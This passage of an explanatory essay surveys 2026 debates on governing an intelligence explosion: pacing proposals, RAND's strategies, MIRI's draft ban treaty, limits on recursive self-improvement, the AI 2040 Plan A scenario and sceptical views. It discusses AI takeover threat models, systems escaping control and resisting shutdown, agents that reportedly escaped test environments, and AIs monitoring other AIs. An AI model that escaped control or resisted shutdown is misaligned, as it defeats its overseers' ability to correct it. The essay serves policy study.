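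Dario Amodei had long presented careful development as a middle way, but he changed his position that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only one step of the essay's three-step plan is a commitment by Anthropic itself, to bring in outside evaluators and give them a desk and an access badge. The other two are requests to everyone else. In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic had done voluntarily toward them.

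Executives from three leading AI companies briefed the United Nations Security Council on September 23, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman and Amodei called for global cooperation and warned that AI systems could escape human control or fall into the wrong hands, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). ABC News' wire story *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) summed up their appeal as a plea for the UN to set controls on the technology they are designing.

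The Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them. The executives' request therefore depended mainly on those two governments. Three days later, Trump ruled out slowing down.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that preparation should go beyond keeping AI systems under control, which is often its supporters' focus. They think AI that can replace human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a decade or less, and that people would then face many hard decisions in quick succession even if the AI behaved well.

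The estimate depends on how fast total research effort would grow and how much progress a given increase would bring. Because discoveries get harder over time, a tenfold increase in researchers doesn't bring ten times the progress for long. Suppose human research effort grows by 4 percent a year. In a simple version of the model economists use for this, effort would have to double every year for ten years, a roughly thousandfold increase, to produce as much progress as a century at the old rate would bring. Human researchers could never multiply that quickly, but AI researchers might. Progress would be much slower if it depended on experiments that extra researchers couldn't speed up.

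MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the last century compressed into ten years. The time from the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 to the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink from almost seven years to eight months. Diplomats, who took another 23 years to open the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, would have had a little over two years, and negotiations, elections and court cases don't speed up just because research does.

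MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems for an aligned superintelligence to solve, but not those that arise before it is available. AI systems might help someone to design a biological weapon before they are good enough to organise a defence against it. In other cases the opportunity to act disappears early. Countries may find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space while none of them knows who will get there first. Advice from a superintelligence on constitutional checks will also come too late if a small group has already seized power.

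People also have to decide who gets to use superintelligent advice, and when. A government that bans its officials from using AI may fall behind events, while a company that keeps its best system to itself may be the only party with good advice. By contrast, society can safely leave a problem such as curing a rare disease to later AI, because waiting doesn't permanently limit society's choices, although the delay harms patients.

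### RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy

RAND, a US research organisation that advises the government, reached a similar conclusion about preparing under uncertainty. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its proposal for the United States, "Freedom of Action", which aims to secure a geopolitical advantage for the country and ensure that humanity survives the transition to superintelligence with its agency intact. RAND distinguishes seven policies but doesn't think anyone yet knows which will achieve these aims, so it recommends spending money now to keep several of them possible.

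| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' efforts |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China, with pooled compute and monitoring |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally through voluntary commitments, independent evaluation and incident reports |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds |
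| Deterrence | Halt its own development above set thresholds and prevent or, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes |
| Continuity of society | Build protected, self-sustaining settlements after everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets, competition and rapid improvement to make AI safe |

The best choice depends on five uncertainties: how near the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether technology controls can stop a rival's programme. For example, if danger is near and countries can cooperate, a moratorium looks attractive. If they can't cooperate but controls work, deterrence becomes possible. If AI is fairly safe, or people face greater dangers without it, acceleration makes more sense.

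RAND's proposed investments would be useful under several of these strategies. They include AI safety research, better knowledge of AI systems and compute at home and abroad, technology to verify agreements, security agencies that can cope with AI, and emergency plans. For instance, a system for tracking large collections of chips would help the United States check compliance with a moratorium, run a joint project with China, or find a programme it wanted to deter.

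Some policy options are available only for a limited time. Once several companies have crossed a given capability threshold, it is too late to halt development below it, and people can copy the software. If the United States buys monitoring tools but doesn't limit development, it may have excellent information only when it is too late to choose a halt. Clark thinks current US policy mostly resembles the acceleration strategy, with nothing spent on proactive safety. He is not neutral, since any of these policies would affect Anthropic, but Trump's public statements support his description.

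Preparation need not include slowing. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), focuses on avoiding disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of thinking), whatever course its development takes. It recommends making the country more resilient and better able to counter adversaries' military AI, and it explicitly does not try to restrict the pace of AI development. This strategy needs no agreement with rivals, but it gives up the extra time that Chan and colleagues want for adaptation.

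### Would the limits hold?

Officials who can tighten a limit can usually loosen it too, and competition gives them a reason to. That reason would grow stronger during an intelligence explosion. If AI progress ran ten times as fast as today, a company that paused for a month would give up about ten months of progress at the present pace. A competitor that kept going could become impossible to catch.

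OpenAI's strategy shows how strong this pressure already is. Pachocki doubts that researchers collectively should greatly accelerate AI research, at least in the short term. Yet OpenAI directs its work toward recursive self-improvement because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to continue. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Future shareholders may have little patience if it holds back while others advance.

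Supporters of adjustable limits reply that this is why companies shouldn't set the limits themselves. A legal cap would bind every competitor in the country, so a careful company wouldn't lose ground to a careless one. Legislators could also set in advance the conditions for relaxing the cap, and require an independent body to confirm that a company has met them. The cap would then stay in place unless a regulator gave reasons for loosening it. A ban wouldn't necessarily be firmer, because governments can repeal bans and withdraw from treaties.

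An adjustable cap works well against rivalry between companies under one government, but much less well against rivalry between states, because the government that enforces the cap may want its own companies to win. A law could oblige a regulator to keep the cap in place, but a frightened legislature could still repeal that law in a week. Adjustable caps are likely to last only if rival states accept similar ones and can check on each other.

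### Does preparation encourage the race?

Some critics fear that plans for managing an intelligence explosion will make one seem normal or inevitable. If respected scientists help write the safety rules, companies can cite those rules as a reason to continue, and the public may stop asking whether the companies should. RAND's stated aim of securing an American advantage could also convince Chinese officials that US safety proposals are part of a competition.

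Karpf welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial incentives, but he asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and thinks society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a more basic objection to Amodei's case for pacing. He thinks Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous. It isn't clear, for instance, how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, or why the United States should expect to control AI powerful enough to make that happen. A plan for slowing that accepts that the United States must stay ahead may permit only as much caution as its lead allows.

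Supporters can reply that most of their proposals don't depend on wanting a race. A government needs to know what AI companies are doing whether it intends to supervise automated research or ban it, and inspectors who can check that companies are obeying a speed limit could also help check that they have stopped. Refusing to prepare wouldn't stop companies that are already automating their research, and it would leave officials with fewer options when they had to respond.

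That reply works well for reporting, auditing and verification, but less well for measures that help a particular country to win. It also assumes that governments would use their new powers to refuse permission. A licence restrains companies only if the regulator sometimes refuses one. If companies always pass the tests, or can change the tests whenever they fail, supervision gives them public approval while barely restricting them. The rules should therefore name a result that would stop a training run, before anyone knows which company it will affect.

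## The case for banning or postponing superintelligence

A regulator can sensibly license a superintelligence only if its developer can show that it is safe. People who want a ban think that no company can do this yet and that nobody knows when one will be able to. They would forbid building superintelligence until the science needed to show safety exists, or at least postpone it long enough to give researchers a fair chance of developing that science.

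### The argument and where it can fail

The argument has four premises, though its supporters often leave the last one unstated:

1. Nobody can yet make a superintelligence reliably do what people want, and companies are on course to build one before anybody can.
2. An intelligence explosion would take AI from a level at which people can correct its mistakes to one at which they can't, too quickly for them to learn from the mistakes in between.
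3. The first serious failure may be final, because a superintelligence that had escaped control could stop people from shutting it down.
4. Extra time would make the danger smaller, and people can get that time at an acceptable price.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI defend the premise about control in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). An automated training process determines a modern AI system's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and nobody can adjust these by hand to give the system a chosen goal. Companies still fail at much easier tasks, such as stopping users from tricking a model into giving forbidden answers.

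A critic can reply, as OpenAI does, that automated researchers may help solve alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. Systems somewhere in between might be both strong enough and safe enough, but nobody has shown whether such a level exists.

Many critics reject the argument's assumption of rapid progress and expect AI to advance gradually. That would weaken the argument but not defeat it. Scher and colleagues think the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. If so, people would have to solve those problems on the first try even if progress were slow. To answer this, a critic has to argue that weaker systems fail in much the same ways as stronger ones, so people can learn from the weaker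 systems' failures. The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 slightly support both sides, because developers did not fully control their systems but could still shut them down and look for the cause.

One reason to doubt that a first failure would be final is that other AI systems might contain a rogue one. Another is that a rogue system would need power stations and factories that people run. These reasons are more reassuring now than they would be after AI systems had taken over much of the economy.

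Scher and colleagues think a ban can be justified without certainty about the premises, because they regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, and most respondents gave a lower figure. Whether 10 percent is enough to justify a ban also depends on how long the ban would last.

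### Prohibition

The MIRI draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Developers had already passed the upper limit by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model. People could go on using R1, but nobody could train another model on that scale. The treaty would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect companies and universities but hardly any households.

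Governments would also forbid research into better methods for training general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their own proposal but think a ban would fail without it. Researchers have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is below the ceiling. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would stay legal.

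The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to take part. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries stopped, developers elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Members would use export controls and sanctions against a state that refused to take part, and could escalate to disrupting its project in other ways. Scher and colleagues don't say how, but states have sometimes bombed nuclear facilities to stop a weapons programme.

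The halt could last for decades. Members might lift it once alignment researchers had several years of success, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place.

AI progress has already put one part of the design in doubt. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone had trained systems that could substantially automate AI research. Otherwise, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI systems already do about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, so a ban adopted now would probably need some limits on running existing models, which Scher and colleagues concede would be more invasive.

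Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, would allow considerably more than MIRI's draft. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments must prohibit some developments, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, but should manage the powerful general systems that already exist. The essay proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model, a thousand times the cap in MIRI's draft, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one.

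Under Aguirre's plan, governments would stop companies from building superintelligence, and international agreements would bind the governments themselves. Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. Manufacturers could limit the size of a cluster by making chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips. They could also make chips that stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renews permission. The regulator could then switch off a model by withholding permission, without sending anybody to the data centre. Many phones already have related hardware that accepts only approved operating systems.

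Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, expects governments to support a ban out of self-interest. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country gains from building AI that could wipe out humanity. In September, Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). The appeal to self-interest works only on governments that accept these premises, because a government that expects to control its superintelligence has a strong interest in building it.

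A single country could also act first. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that the United Kingdom prohibit developing superintelligence on its own soil and then gather a coalition for a global ban. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban would have a practical effect. But Aguirre warns that developers can generally get around a local prohibition by moving.

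### A limit on recursive self-improvement alone

Governments could leave superintelligence legal and prohibit only the quickest way of reaching it, which is to hand the work of improving AI over to AI systems. Companies could still improve AI with human researchers and AI assistants. This limit would address the premise about speed and leave the other premises for later.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, took up the idea in September 2026. On the 7th, he told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that he shared industry insiders' fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, as Reuters reported in *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). He also called on countries that host or supply AI development to agree on international red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*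 (2026).

A week later Türk published an open letter in which he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), he wanted the states that host frontier companies to require reports of serious incidents, verify what AI systems can do and make companies check their effects on human rights. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, writes that Türk also urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have found out how to make it safe. As High Commissioner, Türk can't compel states or companies to act, so his appeal depends on governments that are willing to follow it.

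On September 24, during the UN General Assembly, three civil society groups (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect) published a statement headed "we urge limiting recursive self-improvement". By September 28, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it. The signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. An independent authority would make developers show that their most capable systems, including those used only internally, meet safety requirements. Governments would also prepare ways to shut systems down in an emergency.

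The signatories don't say where the threshold should be, which is the hardest part of the proposal. A useful threshold has to fall somewhere between fully autonomous self-improvement and any AI contribution to building better AI. A limit that covers only full autonomy would change nothing today, because no company has reached that point, while every frontier company already uses AI to help build better AI.

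Governments could cap the share of research that AI systems do without close supervision, but a company could evade the cap by having employees sign off on work they barely understand. Governments could instead require people to decide which changes go into each new training run. This would address the danger more directly, but it would do little good if people approved whatever the AI systems recommended. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration from the campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, makes the simpler demand that developers not design systems able to improve themselves autonomously, though its supporters would still have to define "autonomously".

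In November, leaders of the Future of Life Institute joined other public figures in a statement against Anthropic. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Aguirre asks the company to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. The institute points out that Amodei himself had written that such work must proceed "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic has said it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, so the disagreement is partly about whether it should act before they do.

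### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, wants governments to postpone superintelligence and use the extra years to prepare for it. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. The project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what its six authors think people should do instead, which they call Plan A. They present the scenario, in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios that development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year" (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

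In the scenario, the delay begins in 2029, when the US president proposes an agreement and China accepts. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China accepts because its leaders share American worries about social disruption and loss of control, and because an enforced tie would improve their position, since they are behind. The United States would lose its lead. Trump's refusal to work with China on AI shows how hard it might be for a president to make the offer.

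*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the two countries pausing all new training runs in 2029, though companies may keep running existing models. Most of the world joins them by the end of the year. Research restarts in 2030 under a rule that developers publish almost all of it, while customers' use of the models stays private. This openness lets competitors and outside auditors see how each company trains its models and object to dangerous methods. It would also make it very hard for a company to give a model a hidden loyalty to its owners. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid much of the research that Plan A would have developers publish.

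Publication lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no company or state reaches superintelligence alone. The plan favours larger training runs over cleverer algorithms because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm that people already know. But companies would be publishing their algorithms, so governments could reverse the plan only to the extent that they control the chips needed to use them.

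To discourage either side from leaving the agreement, the United States and China would build new data centres where the other could seize or threaten them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each would expect to lose much of its computing power. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

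In the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, stopping in 2035, when AI equals the best human experts in every field. Researchers then use these systems to work on alignment. Because the systems might not be trustworthy, the researchers keep them in guarded data centres and have AI systems from other companies and countries watch them. Plan A thus relies on the intermediate level that Scher and colleagues doubt, at which AI is capable enough to help with alignment but still weak enough to contain. By 2040, researchers in the scenario understand alignment well enough for regulators to let development continue toward superintelligence. People also begin handing institutions over to AI systems, until they could no longer shut everything down.

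Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Treaties break down, as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did within a few years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous systems. Other threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics would continue, and aligned AI might reduce them. These are reasons to use a delay well, but they don't support 2040 in particular. Alexander also thinks people could safely wait until 2100 after the handover if the AI systems advised it.

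### The alternatives and their odds

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four other plans, B, C, D and S, and with a variant called C+. Hamamoto reports estimates from a supplement by Eli Lifland, one of the authors. The table shows Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the United States attempts each plan starting in early 2029, and the range of odds that five of the authors give for each plan's adoption.

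| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Odds of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and open up AI research | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's programme and spends the larger lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The United States buys time with domestic regulation and measures such as export controls | 45% | 8–25% |
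| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety, without domestic regulation | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Governments halt frontier progress for at least a few years | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. There are no data to check these estimates against, and the people who made them also wrote the plan, but the estimates do show what its supporters believe. The authors think their own recommendation is unlikely to be followed and that a race is the most likely course. Even if the United States tried Plan A, Lifland would put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at more than a quarter.

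Plan S is the closest to MIRI's treaty. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-executed Plan B would be significantly worse than either A or S, because sabotage could lead to war. The choice between A and S depends largely on how long a halt could last. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one reader calls a handover to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and asks why campaigners don't pursue Plan S. The main reply is that a halt would eventually break down and leave the world with the same choice. That is a good argument against relying on a permanent halt, but a twenty-year halt could still be useful if researchers made progress during it.

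Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's director, has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should begin by regulating its own companies, then invite China to match it, according to notes on an interview by Rodriguez and Cox. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, he argues, so slowing American companies would slow them too. One option in the notes is to require companies to reserve 80 percent of their computing power for customers, leaving 20 percent for research and development. A president could start on this without China's consent, which makes it more practical than Plan A, though at first it would look more like C+.

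### What people would give up

A ban would delay or prevent some of the benefits of superintelligence, including medical treatments. Its supporters reply that people can have many of these benefits without superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which announced an October 2025 call for a ban, Aguirre distinguished the AI tools that people want for science and medicine from AI that companies design to replace people. MIRI's draft would still allow current models and specialised systems. MIRI admits that the world would forgo some benefits, but it can't know which ones because nobody knows which cures need a superintelligence.

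A longer delay needs a larger cut in the risk of extinction to justify it. On the assumptions most favourable to haste, a one-year delay must cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, a ten-year delay by about 7 and a twenty-year delay by about 15. If the risk were 10 percent, a ten-year delay would need to remove nearly three quarters of it, and a twenty-year delay would lead to more deaths among people now alive than it prevented, even if it removed the risk entirely.

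This weakens the claim that a 10 percent risk justifies decades of waiting, but only for someone who accepts those assumptions. If superintelligence would prevent a quarter of deaths, the figures fall to about 2 points for ten years and 4 for twenty. Counting future generations makes the case for delay much stronger still. By Lifland's estimates, Plan A improves on a race by 47 points, which would justify a ten-year delay under any of these assumptions if a takeover would kill nearly everyone.

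Plan A also gives up less than a ban, because AI keeps improving for most of the decade. In the scenario, world output grows by about 50 percent in 2032 alone, and Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. The growth figures come from the authors' own economic model, and they acknowledge the figures are uncertain. The gains would be very unequal. A dividend paid from fees on computing power and robots starts at $45,000 a year for each American adult, while people elsewhere receive $1,200 on average. The authors call this a concession to political reality and don't consider it fair.

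### Could the enforcer become a tyrant?

An institution powerful enough to stop every AI developer in the world might turn its means of enforcement against the public or keep superintelligence for itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares play down the danger to the public in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their book. They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues add that the US government already controls exports, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of some nuclear research. These precedents are reassuring as long as inspectors deal only with large data centres.

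A limit on chips would be difficult to maintain because it would have to tighten as training methods improved. If they kept improving threefold each year, the equivalent of today's 16-chip limit would be about two chips after two years and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their proposed ban on research is meant to prevent this, but officials would have to question perhaps tens of thousands of researchers about their work. If chips needed regular permission to run, a government might also be tempted to withhold it from a newspaper or an opposition party. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, openness about how officials use them, and control by several countries, but these safeguards would not stop a government that already ignores its own courts.

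Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, is more worried about what happens when the ban ends. According to Marketing AI Institute, Ball asks how anybody could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. He thinks governments would have to create an approved institution to build it, which would give them sole control of the technology when they already have armies and police. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". His objection applies to MIRI's draft, in which a globally monitored development project is one possible condition for lifting the ban.

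Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. Under a treaty, two governments would at least watch each other, and a halt would give others time to design better checks. But this argument compares a treaty only with an almost unregulated race. Domestic laws could also restrain a company's leaders without giving two governments authority over everyone else's research.

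Plan A spreads power more widely by letting many companies catch up, but power could still become concentrated. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the scenario for letting a majority of nations, with votes weighted by bargaining power, decide which training practices to ban. The strongest states could then impose their preferences without any agreed rules. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raises the possibility that a government convinced of the danger would just take over the AI companies.

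A treaty could lower the risk by requiring many countries' consent before anyone lifts the ban or builds a superintelligence under it. Scher and colleagues instead require only a few governments to approve changes to their agreement, so that the rules can keep up with the technology.

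## The case that there is no explosion to steer

People who want to hasten, supervise or ban an intelligence explosion all think that one might happen. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe the sceptics as an eclectic group who share only a disbelief that AI can or will live up to such high expectations. Fisher and Severini find that the two sides disagree less about the technology than about how technological change has worked in the past. This disagreement affects behaviour now, because people who believe that transformative AI is inevitable have a reason to race for it.

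### Organisations already improve themselves

Around the end of 2012, sbenthall, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, argued that superhuman intelligences already exist. In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, sbenthall counts an organisation's computers as part of it, along with its people. A large company defined this way can do things no individual could, and it keeps getting better at them by hiring analysts, buying computing power and paying for AI research. An artificial superintelligence would therefore have to compete with many powerful rivals.

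Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, had told sbenthall that organisations don't qualify because none beats people at everything and their members' brains have to fit inside skulls. Sbenthall answered that an organisation needs only the skills its goals require, and that much of its thinking happens in computers. The pharmacy chain CVS, for example, collects data whenever customers swipe a loyalty card and searches it for patterns that help it set prices and stock shelves.

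If sbenthall is right, governments should worry less about a future machine than about the goals of existing organisations. One commenter proposed practising on bodies such as Microsoft or the United Nations, because people have time to experiment with them and can still understand their goals. Governments would mainly use familiar tools, such as company law and competition policy.

Other commenters replied that a firm can't copy or rewrite its staff. Teaching a second programmer a body of code takes about as long as teaching the first, but anyone can copy a trained program in full. People also communicate slowly. One commenter estimated that speech and reading carry at most 60 bits per second, while the optic nerve carries about 10 million.

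Sbenthall's supporters pointed out that the developers of Eclipse, a programming tool, use it to write Eclipse itself, so each improvement helps them make the next. A firm can also replace its people with machines one task at a time. The critics' best answer was that people were still involved in such projects, and nobody planned to remove them.

Frontier AI companies now plan to remove people from much of the self-improvement loop. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), Dean Ball forecast that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that most of it would be AI systems that never sleep. Such a company would have the advantages that the commenters attributed to software, so the slow self-improvement of past firms is a poor guide to how fast it would improve. As a company, though, it would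 still have legal duties that a government can enforce.

The argument would fail if a company's progress sped up sharply as AI systems replaced its researchers. Companies began to replace human research labour with AI in 2026, but whether this will make progress explode is still disputed.

### Intelligence as a social achievement

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who belong to a Google research team, reject the idea of a single machine mind raising itself to godlike intelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Science, March 2026), they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life. Primates grew more intelligent as their groups became larger, and language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then made institutions more intelligent than their members. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could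 keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside AI models. When a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 works on a hard problem, it writes out something like a debate, in which several points of view question and correct one another. The debates appeared as a by-product of training that rewarded correct answers. They help explain why these models are more accurate on hard problems, which the researchers showed by amplifying the debates. This is evidence about how models reason, but a debate inside one model doesn't show that further progress depends on a wider society.

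Evans and colleagues recommend what they call "institutional alignment". Developers now correct a model largely by having people rate its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and they don't think it can work for billions of agents. They want AI agents and the people who work with them to have roles like those of judge, attorney and juror in a courtroom, which stay the same whoever fills them. They also want protocols for delegating tasks and checking results.

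They also want AI systems to check one another on behalf of different institutions. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could check whether a government agency's automated risk assessments meet constitutional standards. By contrast, policies against a "monolithic singularity" might target a technology that never exists.

This is a good argument against expecting a single mind, but it gives little reason to rule out a rapid acceleration. The explosion that Chan and colleagues describe already involves a vast workforce of AI systems, which could be social and still very fast. Writing and law took centuries to spread because people had to learn them and pass them on, whereas agents can copy themselves and exchange messages in seconds. Evans and colleagues say that the intelligence explosion is "already here", but they mean the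 spread of mixed groups of people and AI systems, which could happen with or without years of AI progress in a few months.

Their institutions would also need participants who differ. A thousand auditors copied from one model might all miss the same fault, so a regulator would need systems from several developers or a system of its own. Somebody must also be able to enforce the roles, because AI agents can break the limits they are given, as some did when they escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026.

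*AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, calls it a scandal that Vinge's singularity, a "dream of the '90s", still shapes debate. Farrell and Shalizi don't expect even human-level AI to give us a bureaucracy without people.

If copies of one model kept producing better AI with hardly any help from people or outside systems, that would count heavily against the social account. No company had reached that point by early December 2026, and people still directed the research at OpenAI. The year's evidence fits the idea that intelligence grows in mixed groups, though a group inside one secretive company is not the open, plural society that Evans and colleagues have in mind.

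### Adoption sets the pace

The most influential sceptical argument is that AI could become far more capable without quickly changing much outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also written for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They distinguish four processes that people often treat as one, each with a different limit on its speed: researchers invent a method, companies develop products from it, people and firms decide to use the products, and society gradually reorganises around them.

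For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly flagging cases that doctors had already recognized. Testing in the real world finds such mistakes, but it takes time. The game-playing program AlphaZero could learn chess within hours by playing against itself because losing a game hurts nobody, whereas self-driving cars, whose mistakes can injure people,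 took more than two decades to develop.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recursive self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because an AI system can't overcome these external limits by improving its own design. Drugs discovered by a better model, for instance, would still have to be tested on patients. They also expect people to keep control through ordinary engineering, such as giving each system only the access it needs and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

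They have revised parts of this view. At first they thought the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast was just a cognitive bias, but in the guide they accept that it has a real cause. Companies can now give a new ability to everybody at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. They also concede in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

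That concession has since moved from the footnotes into the main argument. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They set it up to gather evidence on subjects including the prospects for recursive self-improvement. They still believe that human and organisational change will affect the pace of social transformation more than AI capabilities will.

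Anyone who cites their work as a reason not to prepare needs separate evidence that there won't be an explosion, because their framework holds only if there isn't one.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* team, disputes this point. It predicts that within two to ten years a self-improvement loop will produce models so capable that claims about what AI can't do will be irrelevant. Today's slow adoption is compatible with both views. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, adds that a technology's effects may arrive gradually at first even if the technology isn't normal.

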